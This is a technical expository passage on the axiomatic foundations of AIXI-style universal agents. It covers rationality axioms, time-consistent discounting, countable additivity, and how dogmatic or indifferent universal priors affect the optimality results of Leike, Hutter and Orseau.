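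| First sweep | Second sweep | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Edge if the light is on, otherwise middle | 1.04 |
| Middle | Middle | 1.00 |
| Edge | Edge, unless it has fallen | 0.80 |
| Middle | Edge | 0.60 |

The best policy gives up 0.05 at the first step for information that is worth 0.09 at the second.

When the light does come on, the robot still prefers to go to the edge, as it had planned. Sunehag and Hutter's general result is that at any history, the agent's preferences about how to continue fit the maximisation of expected reward under probabilities of the form

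Pr(future observations | history so far, planned actions)

This follows almost at once from their definition of learning as conditioning.

Treating each policy as a separate environment also gives each policy its own list of probabilities, and the axioms do not require two lists to agree even where the policies choose the same actions. A robot could think the light is more likely to come on if it plans to go to the edge afterwards than if it plans to stay in the middle. Everitt and colleagues study agents that reason like this. In one of their examples, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence notices that it plans not to pet any kitten it meets, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence goes to the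 doctor. Sunehag and Hutter rule out treating the whole policy as evidence by defining an environment so that an observation can depend only on actions already taken. An agent that spreads its belief over such environments must give the light the same probability under both of the robot's plans.

### One task or every task

Suppose someone watches the robot sweep the corner and then go to the edge because the light is on. Even if the observer knows the rewards and how reliable the light is, they can't work out the robot's exact probability for the shut gate, because any value between about 0.67 and 0.79 makes the same policy best. The robot may not use a probability at all, since one built with the fixed rule "corner first, then the edge if the light is on" would act identically.

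The observer learns more by changing the rewards. If the reward for the corner is 0.40 instead of 0.45, a robot whose probability is 0.7 sweeps the middle twice, while one whose probability is 0.75 still starts in the corner. This is why Sunehag and Hutter attribute implicit probabilities only to an agent that can judge every reward structure.

This qualification matters for an agent with one fixed reward signal. In the 2015 version of the theory, the rewards are part of the history, so each history has only one possible total. But applying the theorem requires knowing what the agent would choose if the same histories had different rewards. A program that takes the reward function as an input can be rerun with a different one to find out. For an agent trained on a single signal, these choices may be undefined, and its policy may fit many different beliefs equally well. A universal agent comes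 closer to meeting the condition, because its possible environments reward every kind of behaviour, but it still acts in only one of them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result that assumes competence instead of axioms. Their agent receives goals made up of many sub-goals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these conditions, the agent's policy alone determines the probability P of each transition, with an error of at most

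√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals. If P = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.045.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Suppose someone carries the robot back upstairs after every fall. The robot can press a left button and then try to fall at most k times in its next 100 sweeps of the edge, or press a right button and then try to fall more than k times. Its first press shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. If the true chance of a fall is 0.1 and k is gradually raised, a competent robot switches from the right button to the left when k reaches about 10. Richens and colleagues locate a probability by varying this count, whereas Sunehag and Hutter vary the stakes.

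Counting takes many steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities if it only has to reach its goals at the very next step. Even a perfect policy for all such goals reveals nothing about those probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half, and to environments the agent only partly observes. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

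Sunehag and Hutter's axioms allow an agent's probabilities to be badly wrong, whereas the competence theorem recovers the real transition probabilities, because an agent with badly wrong ones would fail at some of its goals. Both results apply only to agents that respond to many different tasks, so neither shows that an agent with one fixed reward signal has a probabilistic model of its world.

### Why an agent may abandon its plan

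Choosing a policy once, at the start, is equivalent to choosing step by step only if the agent still wants to follow the policy later. It may not want to, even if it learns by Bayes' rule and nothing surprising happens. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note for example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

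Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model such choices, produces this reversal. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + 0.2d. At the start, the $100 is worth 100 / 7 ≈ 14.3 and the $110 is worth 110 / 7.2 ≈ 15.3, so the agent plans to wait. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 110 / 1.2 ≈ 91.7, so it takes the $100. The two values are equal when the $100 is five days away. With geometric discounting, waiting one more day always multiplies the value by γ, so the agent prefers the $110 if γ is above about 0.909, however far away the two dates are.

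Lattimore and Hutter found the exact condition for consistency. Let w(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. It never changes its plans, in any environment, exactly when for every k there is a number αₖ such that

w(k, t) = αₖ · w(1, t) for all t ≥ k

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if the ratio between two weights changes over time, we can choose two rewards whose order also changes.

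If the weights depend only on the delay, as in the example with dollars, geometric discounting alone satisfies the condition, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. Weights tied to fixed dates also satisfy the condition, so an agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed final step T, as in Sunehag and Hutter's 2011 construction, is consistent.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can either wait or stop and collect a single reward. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one waits at the first step, planning to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it waits again because the next reward is 3/4, and it continues this way without ever collecting a reward. A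 geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 plans from the start to stop at the third step and follows that plan.

Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth in this way, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few games have rewards like these. They also proved that small departures from consistency, such as those from rounding errors, do the agent little harm.

An agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent can treat each time step as a different player in a game, with that step's weights as the player's preferences. Lattimore and Hutter proved that there is always a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone, but there may be several. In the waiting environment, the agent that looks two steps ahead has two such policies. One is to stop at any odd-numbered step, which earns it 1/2, and the other is to stop at any even-numbered step, which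 earns it 2/3.

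## Infinitely many environments and the derivation of AIXI

A universal agent has to allow for infinitely many environments. Computable environments form an infinite list, because programs do, so a bet on which of them is true has an infinite sequence of payoffs, one for each environment. Sunehag and Hutter carried their four axioms over to such bets almost unchanged, but the conclusion now depends on which infinite bets the agent must be able to judge.

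### Bets with endless lists of payoffs

Suppose the gate across the stairs is shut when the robot starts work, but someone will eventually open it, and the robot can't see when. Outcome 1 is that the gate opens just before the first sweep, outcome 2 that it opens just before the second, and so on. A bet is then an infinite list x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

With finitely many outcomes, the boundary between accepted and rejected bets is a flat surface that a list of probabilities describes completely. With infinitely many outcomes, some flat surfaces have no such description. Sunehag and Hutter compare two sets of bets.

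The first contains only bets whose payoffs fade to zero, such as (1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, …). Replacing all payoffs after the nth by zero barely changes such a bet if n is large. The agent's decisions about these cut-off bets, each of which involves finitely many outcomes, therefore settle its decisions about the whole. It accepts a bet if p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. These probabilities are countably additive, which according to *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) means that the probability of any endless series of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that the gate opens before an even-numbered sweep, for example, is p₂ + p₄ + p₆ + …

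The second set contains all bounded bets, whose payoffs stay between two fixed limits. It includes (1, 1, 1, …), and no matter how late this bet is cut off, the discarded part still contains payoffs of 1. For bounded bets, the axioms guarantee only finite additivity, which means that probabilities must add up correctly for any finite number of events but may not for infinitely many.

### An agent that goes by long-run averages

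Sunehag and Hutter give the example of an agent that values a bet at its long-run average, the limit of (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n as n grows. It values the bet (0, 1, 0, 1, …) at 1/2, so it gives probability 1/2 to the gate opening before an even-numbered sweep. It also accepts a bet that loses 1,000 if the gate opens within the first million sweeps and wins 0.01 otherwise. The agent gives each individual outcome probability zero, although it is certain that one of them will happen. Some bounded bets have no long-run average, such as one that alternates between longer and longer runs of 0s and 1s, but the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that the rule can be extended consistently to them.

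Sunehag and Hutter's example agent violates the fourth axiom because it accepts every bet whose long-run average is zero or more. The bet (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) is a sure profit, but its long-run average is zero, so the agent also accepts the opposite bet, which is a sure loss. This can be fixed with a tie-breaking rule under which the agent uses the sum x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + … to decide when the average is zero.

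The repaired agent satisfies all four axioms, and the probabilities an observer infers from its choices depend on which bets it is offered. Every fading bet has a long-run average of zero, so the tie-breaking rule decides all of them. An observer who offered only fading bets would conclude that the agent's probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while one who could offer any bounded bet would conclude that they are all zero.

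An agent with such beliefs is certain that someone will open the gate, yet it plans as if nobody ever would. With γ = 0.9, as before, always sweeping the edge is worth 4.74 if the gate opens before the first sweep, 5.26 if it opens before the second, 5.74 if it opens before the third, and so on, approaching 10. The long-run average of these values is 10, more than the policy earns in any environment on the list. Experience doesn't help much, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. As long as the evidence leaves infinitely many opening times possible, each of them still has probability zero.

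Bayesians have long disagreed about whether rationality rules out beliefs like these. According to *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, de Finetti and Savage thought finite additivity was enough. The same work gives the main argument for requiring countable additivity, which is that many theorems showing that people with different priors come to agree as they share more evidence depend on it. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) adds a technical drawback of doing without it, which is that expected values under merely finitely additive probabilities are defined only for bounded payoffs. The first of these arguments seems decisive for a universal agent, because the agent is supposed to learn from evidence which environment on the list it is in.

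### Monotone decisions

If the agent judges only fading bets, the theorem needs an assumption that Sunehag and Hutter do not list. A counterexample is an agent that accepts every bet whose payoffs are positive from some point on and rejects every bet whose payoffs are negative from some point on, whatever comes earlier. A standard device called an ultrafilter extends this rule consistently to bets whose signs never settle. On fading bets, this agent satisfies all four axioms. Yet it accepts (−1000, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …), and it would accept a loss of any size on any single outcome in return for tiny gains later, so no list of probabilities fits its decisions.

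The proof fails because every bet this agent accepts has bets arbitrarily close to it that the agent rejects. The proof works if we assume the agent accepts at least one bet firmly, meaning that it also accepts every bet whose payoffs all differ from that bet's by less than some fixed amount. The axioms already imply this for bounded bets, since any bet whose payoffs all differ from (1, 1, 1, …) by less than 1/2 is a sure profit.

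Sunehag and Hutter also point out that a still larger set of bets can restore countable additivity. If payoffs may grow, but more slowly than the outcome's number, then the probabilities must shrink fast enough for p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + … to be finite. This result also depends largely on the added assumption. Two bets now count as close even if their late payoffs differ by a lot, so an agent whose decisions survive small changes must already give little weight to late outcomes.

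For ordinary bounded bets, Sunehag and Hutter add a condition on the agent's decisions. They call an agent monotone if, for every bounded bet x, it makes the same decision about x as about every sufficiently late cut-off of x. They prove that a monotone agent that satisfies the axioms has ordinary, countably additive probabilities. The main step is to show that the agent rejects any bet x for which p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … is negative. The sum is also negative for every sufficiently late cut-off, so the agent rejects those cut-offs and, by monotonicity, x itself. The repaired long-run-average agent is not monotone. It accepts (−10, 1, 1, 1, …), which has an average of 1, but rejects every cut-off, because each cut-off has an average of zero and a tie-breaking sum below −4.

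Sunehag and Hutter describe agents with ordinary probabilities as exactly the monotone ones, but the converse fails for bets worth exactly zero. Take an agent with the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on:

| Bet | Value of the whole bet | Values of its cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1, −1, …) | 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … |
| (−1, 3, −3, 3, …) | 0 | −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, 1/16, … |

An agent that is indifferent to all bets worth zero is not monotone, because it strictly accepts every cut-off of the first bet but is indifferent to the bet itself. Breaking the tie in favour of accepting would make it monotone on this bet. No tie-breaking rule works for the second bet, because the decision about its cut-offs changes at every step. One can build a similar bet from any infinite list of positive probabilities by choosing payoffs that make the running total cross zero repeatedly, by ever smaller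 amounts. Taken literally, the condition therefore excludes every agent that gives positive probability to infinitely many outcomes, as a universal agent must.

A weaker condition avoids the problem by requiring only that if the agent accepts a bet and does not also find it rejectable, the same is true of every late enough cut-off. Agents with ordinary probabilities satisfy this condition as long as they are indifferent to all bets worth zero, and it still excludes the long-run-average agent. The economist Kenneth Arrow used a condition of this form in 1970 to get countable additivity from axioms like Savage's. As *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles* (2024) explains, Arrow's condition says that an agent who strictly prefers X to Y must still do so when X is replaced by some fixed payoff on a small enough event from a series of events that shrinks to nothing. *Subjective inference*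 (2025) cites Villegas's 1964 proof that if probabilities represent comparisons of which event is more likely, those probabilities are countably additive if and only if a continuity condition holds.

### Every policy is a bet on which environment is true

A policy earns some value in each environment, so it amounts to a bet on which environment is true:

π corresponds to the bet ( V(π, ν₁), V(π, ν₂), V(π, ν₃), … )

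For the robot, always sweeping the middle is the bet (5, 5, 5, …), and always sweeping the edge is the bet (4.74, 5.26, 5.74, 6.16, …). Neither sequence tends to zero, so the relevant set is the bounded bets. Choosing the edge over the middle means accepting the bet given by their difference, (−0.26, 0.26, 0.74, 1.16, …).

If the agent satisfies the axioms together with the monotonicity condition in its weaker form, it has a weight w(ν) for each environment, and it prefers the policy with the highest weighted sum

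Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) showed that this sum equals V(π, ξ), the value of π in the mixture ξ of all the environments with the same weights. An agent that maximises the sum therefore maximises value in a mixture, which is the general form of AIXI.

With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always sweeping the edge is worth about 5.22 to the robot. It does better if it starts at the edge and retreats to the middle before the gate is too likely to be open. The best policy retreats after three sweeps at the edge and is worth about 5.33. The long-run-average agent would never retreat, because it assigns a value of 10 to staying at the edge and less to any policy that eventually retreats.

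The derivation again depends on the agent's decisions about hypothetical bets, in this case bets that do not correspond to the difference between any two policies. The axioms also allow an agent to give some environments zero weight, so it can satisfy them and still rule out the true environment from the start. A designer who wants a universal agent therefore has to require positive weights separately. Sunehag and Hutter wrote in 2015 that only agents of AIXI's general form satisfy strict rationality, but they define that form with strictly positive weights, which the axioms do not guarantee.

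### Relative reward

The 2011 paper does not discount rewards. It assumes instead that every environment offers a positive but finite total. These totals may differ enormously, so Sunehag and Hutter also express each policy's value as a share of V*(ν), the best total that any policy can achieve in ν. Setting p(ν) = w(ν) · V*(ν) gives

Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = Σ p(ν) · V(π, ν) / V*(ν)

so maximising expected reward with weights w is the same as maximising expected relative reward with weights p. If the gate is either shut for good or open from the start, the best values are 10 and 5. Weights of 10% and 90% for reward then correspond to weights of about 18% and 82% for relative reward. One can normalise both sets of weights only if their sums are finite. If the best totals are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the weights for relative reward are also 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the corresponding weights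 for reward are all 1, and their sum is infinite.

The two criteria can separate later, because the best attainable reward changes as the agent acts. Suppose an agent gives environment A a weight of 40% and environment B a weight of 60%, and each offers up to 10 in total. Most of A's reward lies to the right, and all of B's lies to the left. The agent goes left and learns nothing about which environment it is in. From there, A offers at most 1 and B still offers 10. The agent now has two options:

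| | In A | In B | Expected reward | Expected relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Second option | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

At the start, both criteria favoured going left and then taking the second option. An agent that recalculates relative reward now takes the first option instead, so it is not time-consistent.

### The 2011 optimality theorem

An agent that does best on average over all environments may not succeed in the true one, so Sunehag and Hutter asked under what conditions the agent eventually does as well as possible in whichever environment it is in. They measure its skill at step k, Wₖ(π, ν), as the reward policy π earns from step k onwards in environment ν, divided by the most any policy could still earn there.

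Their theorem assumes that the agent gives positive weight to every environment in a countable class, and that there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … such that, for every environment ν in the class, Wₖ(πₖ, ν) approaches 1 if ν is the true environment. Under these assumptions, the skill of the agent that maximises expected relative reward also approaches 1 in the true environment μ.

Write π° for the agent's policy and pₖ(ν) for its weights at step k. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

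pₖ(μ) · (1 − Wₖ(π°, μ)) ≤ Σ pₖ(ν) · (1 − Wₖ(π°, ν)) ≤ Σ pₖ(ν) · (1 − Wₖ(πₖ, ν))

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the sum, and no term is negative. The second holds if π° has the highest expected relative reward from step k onwards. The last sum approaches zero by assumption. Observations remove only the environments they contradict, so the weight of the true environment never falls below its starting value. The agent's shortfall in μ must therefore also approach zero.

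The argument for the second inequality has a gap. It requires the agent to follow the plan that looks best at step k, but an agent that recalculates relative reward at every step may abandon that plan, as in the example with A and B. Hutter's 2002 theorem, on which Sunehag and Hutter modelled theirs, avoids this problem because it concerns expected discounted reward, with discount weights tied to fixed dates. It also deals properly with random environments, where an unlucky run of observations can reduce the weight of the true environment. Hutter proved that, with probability 1, this weight does not shrink to zero.

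The assumption that some sequence of policies succeeds everywhere is very strong, but Hutter showed that it holds for an important class of environments, those with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which some policy visits every state again and again. No mistake is permanent there, so an agent can explore at random for a while and then exploit what it has learned. With a lifetime of m steps, Hutter's policy explores for roughly m^(2/3) of them, and its average loss per step shrinks like m^(−1/3). For a million steps, it explores for about 10,000 and its loss is proportional to 1/100. If the agent discounts, it must also become increasingly patient, for example by giving weight 1/k² to the reward at step k. A constant γ is not enough, because the agent then always looks equally far ahead and exploring never becomes a negligible part of its future. The cleaning robot meets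 neither condition, since it uses γ = 0.9 and cannot get up after a fall.

For the class of all computable environments, the assumption is false. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved this for deterministic policies with an agent that can only go up or down. In the first environment, going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. With γ = 0.9, going down three times in a row noticeably reduces the agent's value, so a policy that approaches the optimum must at some point stop doing this for good. The second environment is identical up to that point. Afterwards, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The policy still never goes down three times in a row after that point, because its observations and rewards are the same in both environments. Its reward stays at or below 1/2 per step, while always going down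 from any later point would have a value of at least 0.81 on the same scale.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states that Hutter's theorem does not apply to AIXI's class of all computable environments, because no policy succeeds in all of them. Randomness partly avoids this problem. Kim and Lee proved that an agent that predicts its own future rewards and keeps exploring at random comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in the long run, if its possible predictors include the correct one. Optimistic agents reach the optimum under other assumptions.

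Even an agent that meets this standard may do badly. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent trapped forever in a terrible state counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

### Where the preference for short programs comes from

None of the axioms favours simple environments. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter set out what else one has to assume. They start with prediction. A hidden program produces a sequence of bits, and the agent has to choose a program of its own whose output serves as its forecast. All programs run on a fixed "reference machine", a universal computer that can imitate any other. The paper derives Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's method of predicting sequences by weighing all programs, from four principles:

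| Principle | What it settles | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | The possibilities are programs | There would be no definite list to have beliefs about |
| Rationality | The agent has weights for them | It could always choose the same short program |
| Indifference | What the weights are at the start | It could start with any prior |
| Time consistency | The weights change by Bayes' rule | It could later change its mind about its prior |

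Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that they build computability into the task by asking the agent for a program. This gives a definite list of what the agent should consider possible, which would otherwise be an open question. They define rationality by the axioms for fading bets, so the reward for a given forecast must shrink towards zero further down the list of programs that might be true. They admit that this is somewhat restrictive, since it means lower stakes in environments further down the list. Their own example, which pays 1 for a correct next bit and −1 for a wrong one, doesn't satisfy this requirement. The theorem for bounded bets covers that example but requires the monotonicity condition.

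The preference for short programs comes entirely from indifference and the way the possibilities are coded. Suppose a closed box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code uses a first digit to separate vegetables from fruit and a second to separate apples from oranges. An agent that is indifferent between the values of each digit gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code instead uses a different single letter for each object, an indifferent agent gives all three the same probability. The carrot is more likely under the first code only because its description is shorter.

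A program is a description in this sense, written for the reference machine. If the agent is indifferent between 0 and 1 at every position, a program of L bits has weight 2^(−L). Solomonoff's prior for a string is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with that string. Because some programs stop after a few bits, the prior's values can sum to less than one. Counting only the shortest program for each output gives weights of 2^(−K), where K is that program's length. These weights differ from the full sums by at most a constant factor.

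To get from prediction to AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter replace sequences with environments that respond to actions, and forecasts with policies. They keep the other principles. Limiting the list to deterministic programs is less restrictive than it seems, because the resulting prior exactly equals a mixture over a much larger class that includes random environments. Roughly, a random environment is a deterministic program that reads some of its input as coin tosses.

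Indifference cannot settle the choice of reference machine, because it has a definite meaning only once the machine is fixed. Universality limits the effect of this choice, since if a program of n bits makes the reference machine imitate another machine, the reference machine's weights are at least 2^(−n) times the other machine's. With n = 100, however, the weights can still differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. In pure prediction, the data eventually outweigh any constant factor, and Solomonoff's convergence results depend on this. But with a badly chosen machine, an agent that acts may never collect those data, like the robot that never goes near the stairs. Sunehag and Hutter accepted in 2015 that the choice of prior can never be fully objective.

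## How much the axioms leave to the prior

Strict rationality requires an agent to have weights for the possible environments but does not determine them. A designer can also require every computable environment to have a positive weight, which makes the prior "universal". Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this requirement hardly constrains the agent's behavior, because for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI behave nearly as that policy does.

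Their proofs rely on the fact that any universal prior stays universal if we cut all its weights to 1% of their size and give the other 99% to a single computable environment. It stays universal because every environment still has a positive weight.

### The dogmatic prior

Suppose the cleaning robot always sweeps the middle of the room, where each sweep gives a reward of 0.5. If we multiply values by 1 − γ to keep them between 0 and 1, this policy has a value of 0.5. Suppose also that the robot gives a weight of 99% to an environment in which sweeping anywhere else even once brings zero reward forever. Until the robot sweeps elsewhere, this environment behaves exactly as the rest of the prior predicts.

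If the robot departs from its habit, it expects to earn nothing with probability 0.99 and at most 1 with probability 0.01. A departure is therefore worth at most 0.01, so the robot stays in the middle of the room, even if the house has no stairs. Experience doesn't help, because Bayes' rule shifts weight between hypotheses only when they predict different things, and the robot's hypotheses agree about everything that happens in the middle. The odds are therefore still 99 to 1 after a million sweeps.

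Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and observations. Take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any positive number ε. Then there is another universal mixture under which π's action is the only optimal one after every history h that π can produce and for which

V(π, ξ, h) > ε

The new mixture gives weight 1/2 to an environment that copies ξ until the agent departs from π and gives zero reward afterwards, and weight ε/2 to ξ itself. With ε = 0.01, the ratio of these weights is about 99 to 1, as in the robot's case. The condition on V means that the agent may abandon its habit once it expects almost no reward from it, since it then has little reward to lose.

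Because of discounting, the agent can be made to imitate π almost completely. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the 44th step make up less than 1% of the total value. There are only finitely many histories of up to 44 steps, and π has a positive value after each, so we can choose an ε below the smallest of these values. In every environment, AIXI then earns within 0.01 of what π earns. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, π doesn't have to be computable.

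A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than chance. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, but its habit gets only every third bit right. It then averages 1/3 per step, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem in this task, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices. Leike and Hutter also note an exception for the finite environments in which Hutter's 2002 theorem guarantees that an increasingly patient agent succeeds, because nothing in those environments can punish the agent forever.

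### The indifference prior

A universal prior can also leave AIXI with no preferences. Constructing such a prior requires a fixed lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count.

With two actions, the reference machine puts m extra bits in front of every ordinary program. At each step, one of these bits determines whether the agent's action reaches the environment unchanged or is swapped for the other action. All strings of m bits have the same length, so they have the same weight. If sweeping the edge earns 1 and sweeping the middle earns 0.5 in one environment, an equally likely environment has these rewards swapped, so both actions are worth 0.75.

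The first reward may reveal the first bit, but it gives no information about the second, so the agent is just as undecided at the next step. Every policy is optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The theorem fails if the lifetime is extended beyond m without changing the machine.

### Which behaviour the axioms rule out

A dogmatic agent satisfies the axioms of strict rationality, and its prior excludes no computable environment. Watching an agent perform one task can therefore hardly ever show that it violates the axioms, however badly it does.

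The axioms do require the agent's decisions to be consistent with one another. If the robot is 99% sure that a departure brings zero reward forever, it must still depart when its habit is worth only 0.001 and a safe departure would be worth 1, because a 1% chance of 1 is worth 0.01. Testing this requires changing the rewards, as with the earlier bets on the gate. We can predict little from the axioms about what an agent with one fixed reward signal will do unless we also know its prior.

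### Pareto optimality and the Legg–Hutter measure

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard doesn't depend on the prior, and Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets it whatever its weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets it if the class of environments contains all computable ones, so in that case it can't exclude bad agents.

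To show that every policy is Pareto optimal, suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Now consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action, and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B there, so B is not at least as good as A in every environment. This environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Even a robot that deliberately throws itself down the stairs is Pareto optimal, because some computable environment gives it high reward for doing so.

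Another standard averages over environments. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν and w is a universal prior. AIXI maximises this same sum, so it gets the highest score by definition if its own weights are the ones in the measure. Leike and Hutter showed what happens otherwise:

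| Agent | Weights in the measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior | Any universal prior | Within 0.01 of the lowest possible |
| AIXI with any universal prior | A suitable universal prior | At most 0.01, while other agents reach 0.99 |
| Any computable policy | A suitable universal prior | Within 0.01 of the highest possible |

The middle row has the simplest construction, which gives 99% of the measure's weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The last row applies even to an agent that does nothing. Any smaller positive number can replace 0.01.

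In 2026, Genewein and colleagues used the Legg–Hutter score to picture a scale from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, though they say they do not mean it literally. AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but an agent that does nothing comes very close to the highest under a prior that suits that agent. AIXI's optimality is therefore only as interesting as the case for its prior weights. Genewein and colleagues argue that the preference for simple environments follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory, but as the derivation of that preference showed, those principles do not select a reference machine.

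### Why Bayesian agents stop exploring

The problem also arises with sensible priors, not only with the contrived ones in these proofs. In 2004, Hutter conjectured that AIXI is "weakly asymptotically optimal", meaning that its average shortfall from the best attainable value shrinks to zero over time in every computable environment. Such an agent can make serious mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010 and returned to the subject in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). According to Lattimore and Hutter, his result covers every Bayesian agent with a static prior, and the key step is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

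The earlier example of an agent that goes up or down shows why. Going up is worth 0.5, and going down three times in a row may unlock a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, a successful test is worth 0.81 and a failed one about 0.36, because the agent loses three rewards before it goes back up. Testing is better than always going up only if the chance of success is above about 30%.

Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to the large reward never becoming available, and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to its becoming available from step 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent waits a few steps, until the reward is more likely to be available, and then tests. If the test fails, the agent can rule out all the starting times so far. The chance that the reward will ever become available is then at most 20%, so the agent never tests again. If the reward becomes available at step 100, the agent keeps a value of 0.5 forever when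 it could have had 0.81.

Different weights would only delay this. The weights of all the starting times add up to at most 1, so after enough failed tests the remaining weights are too small to justify another test.

The agent is right to stop exploring, given its own beliefs. Genewein and colleagues, who include Orseau, say that AIXI balances exploration against reward automatically, since it explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough. This is compatible with Orseau's theorem, because an agent can do best on average over environments without succeeding in all of them.

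### Restricting the reference machine

Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, so an obvious reply is to require a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define natural machines. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with short translation programs more likely than long ones. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists.

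A more modest proposal would require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and some ordinary one. Someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine, but the requirement excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because that prior's machine needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program. The requirement hardly affects the dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and translation in the other direction is also short if the habit is easy to describe.

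A 7-bit difference between priors matters very little in prediction. If a predictor's prior gives every sequence at least 1/128 of the probability that another prior gives it, then its total loss, measured in bits, is at most 7 higher over a sequence of any length. AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly. But it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take, so a 7-bit difference in its prior can determine everything it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) still describes this as a limit on what AIXI can guarantee.

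The most developed recent defence of universal priors, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), concerns prediction. It starts from the fact that data alone never give a reason to prefer one prediction over another. In its example, an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we have seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits these data and maps 0 to 0. The remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits, but maps 0 to 9. Among all the functions that fit, equal numbers map 0 to each of the 19 possible values. Past success with simple functions does not by itself justify choosing a simple one here, because inferring from past problems to the next one raises the same difficulty.

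Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language of description, and propose accessibility instead. Their predictor favours short programs that can consult everything the observer already has, such as files, software and the web. A predictor with next year's share prices written into it may do better, but nobody can obtain it now. They prove that, for any data and any rival predictor,

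extra loss compared with the rival ≤ what the rival's code reveals about the data beyond the observer's information + a constant

A rival can therefore do much better only if it already contained part of the answer. This is a good reason to predict with short programs. It also makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, because the information the observer can consult includes any better machine it knows of.

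However, the theorem does not extend to action. It holds only up to a constant that depends on the machine, and even a constant of a few bits can allow a dogmatic prior. A designer who wants to exclude such priors needs an argument about which actions are worth trying, which a bound on prediction errors doesn't provide.

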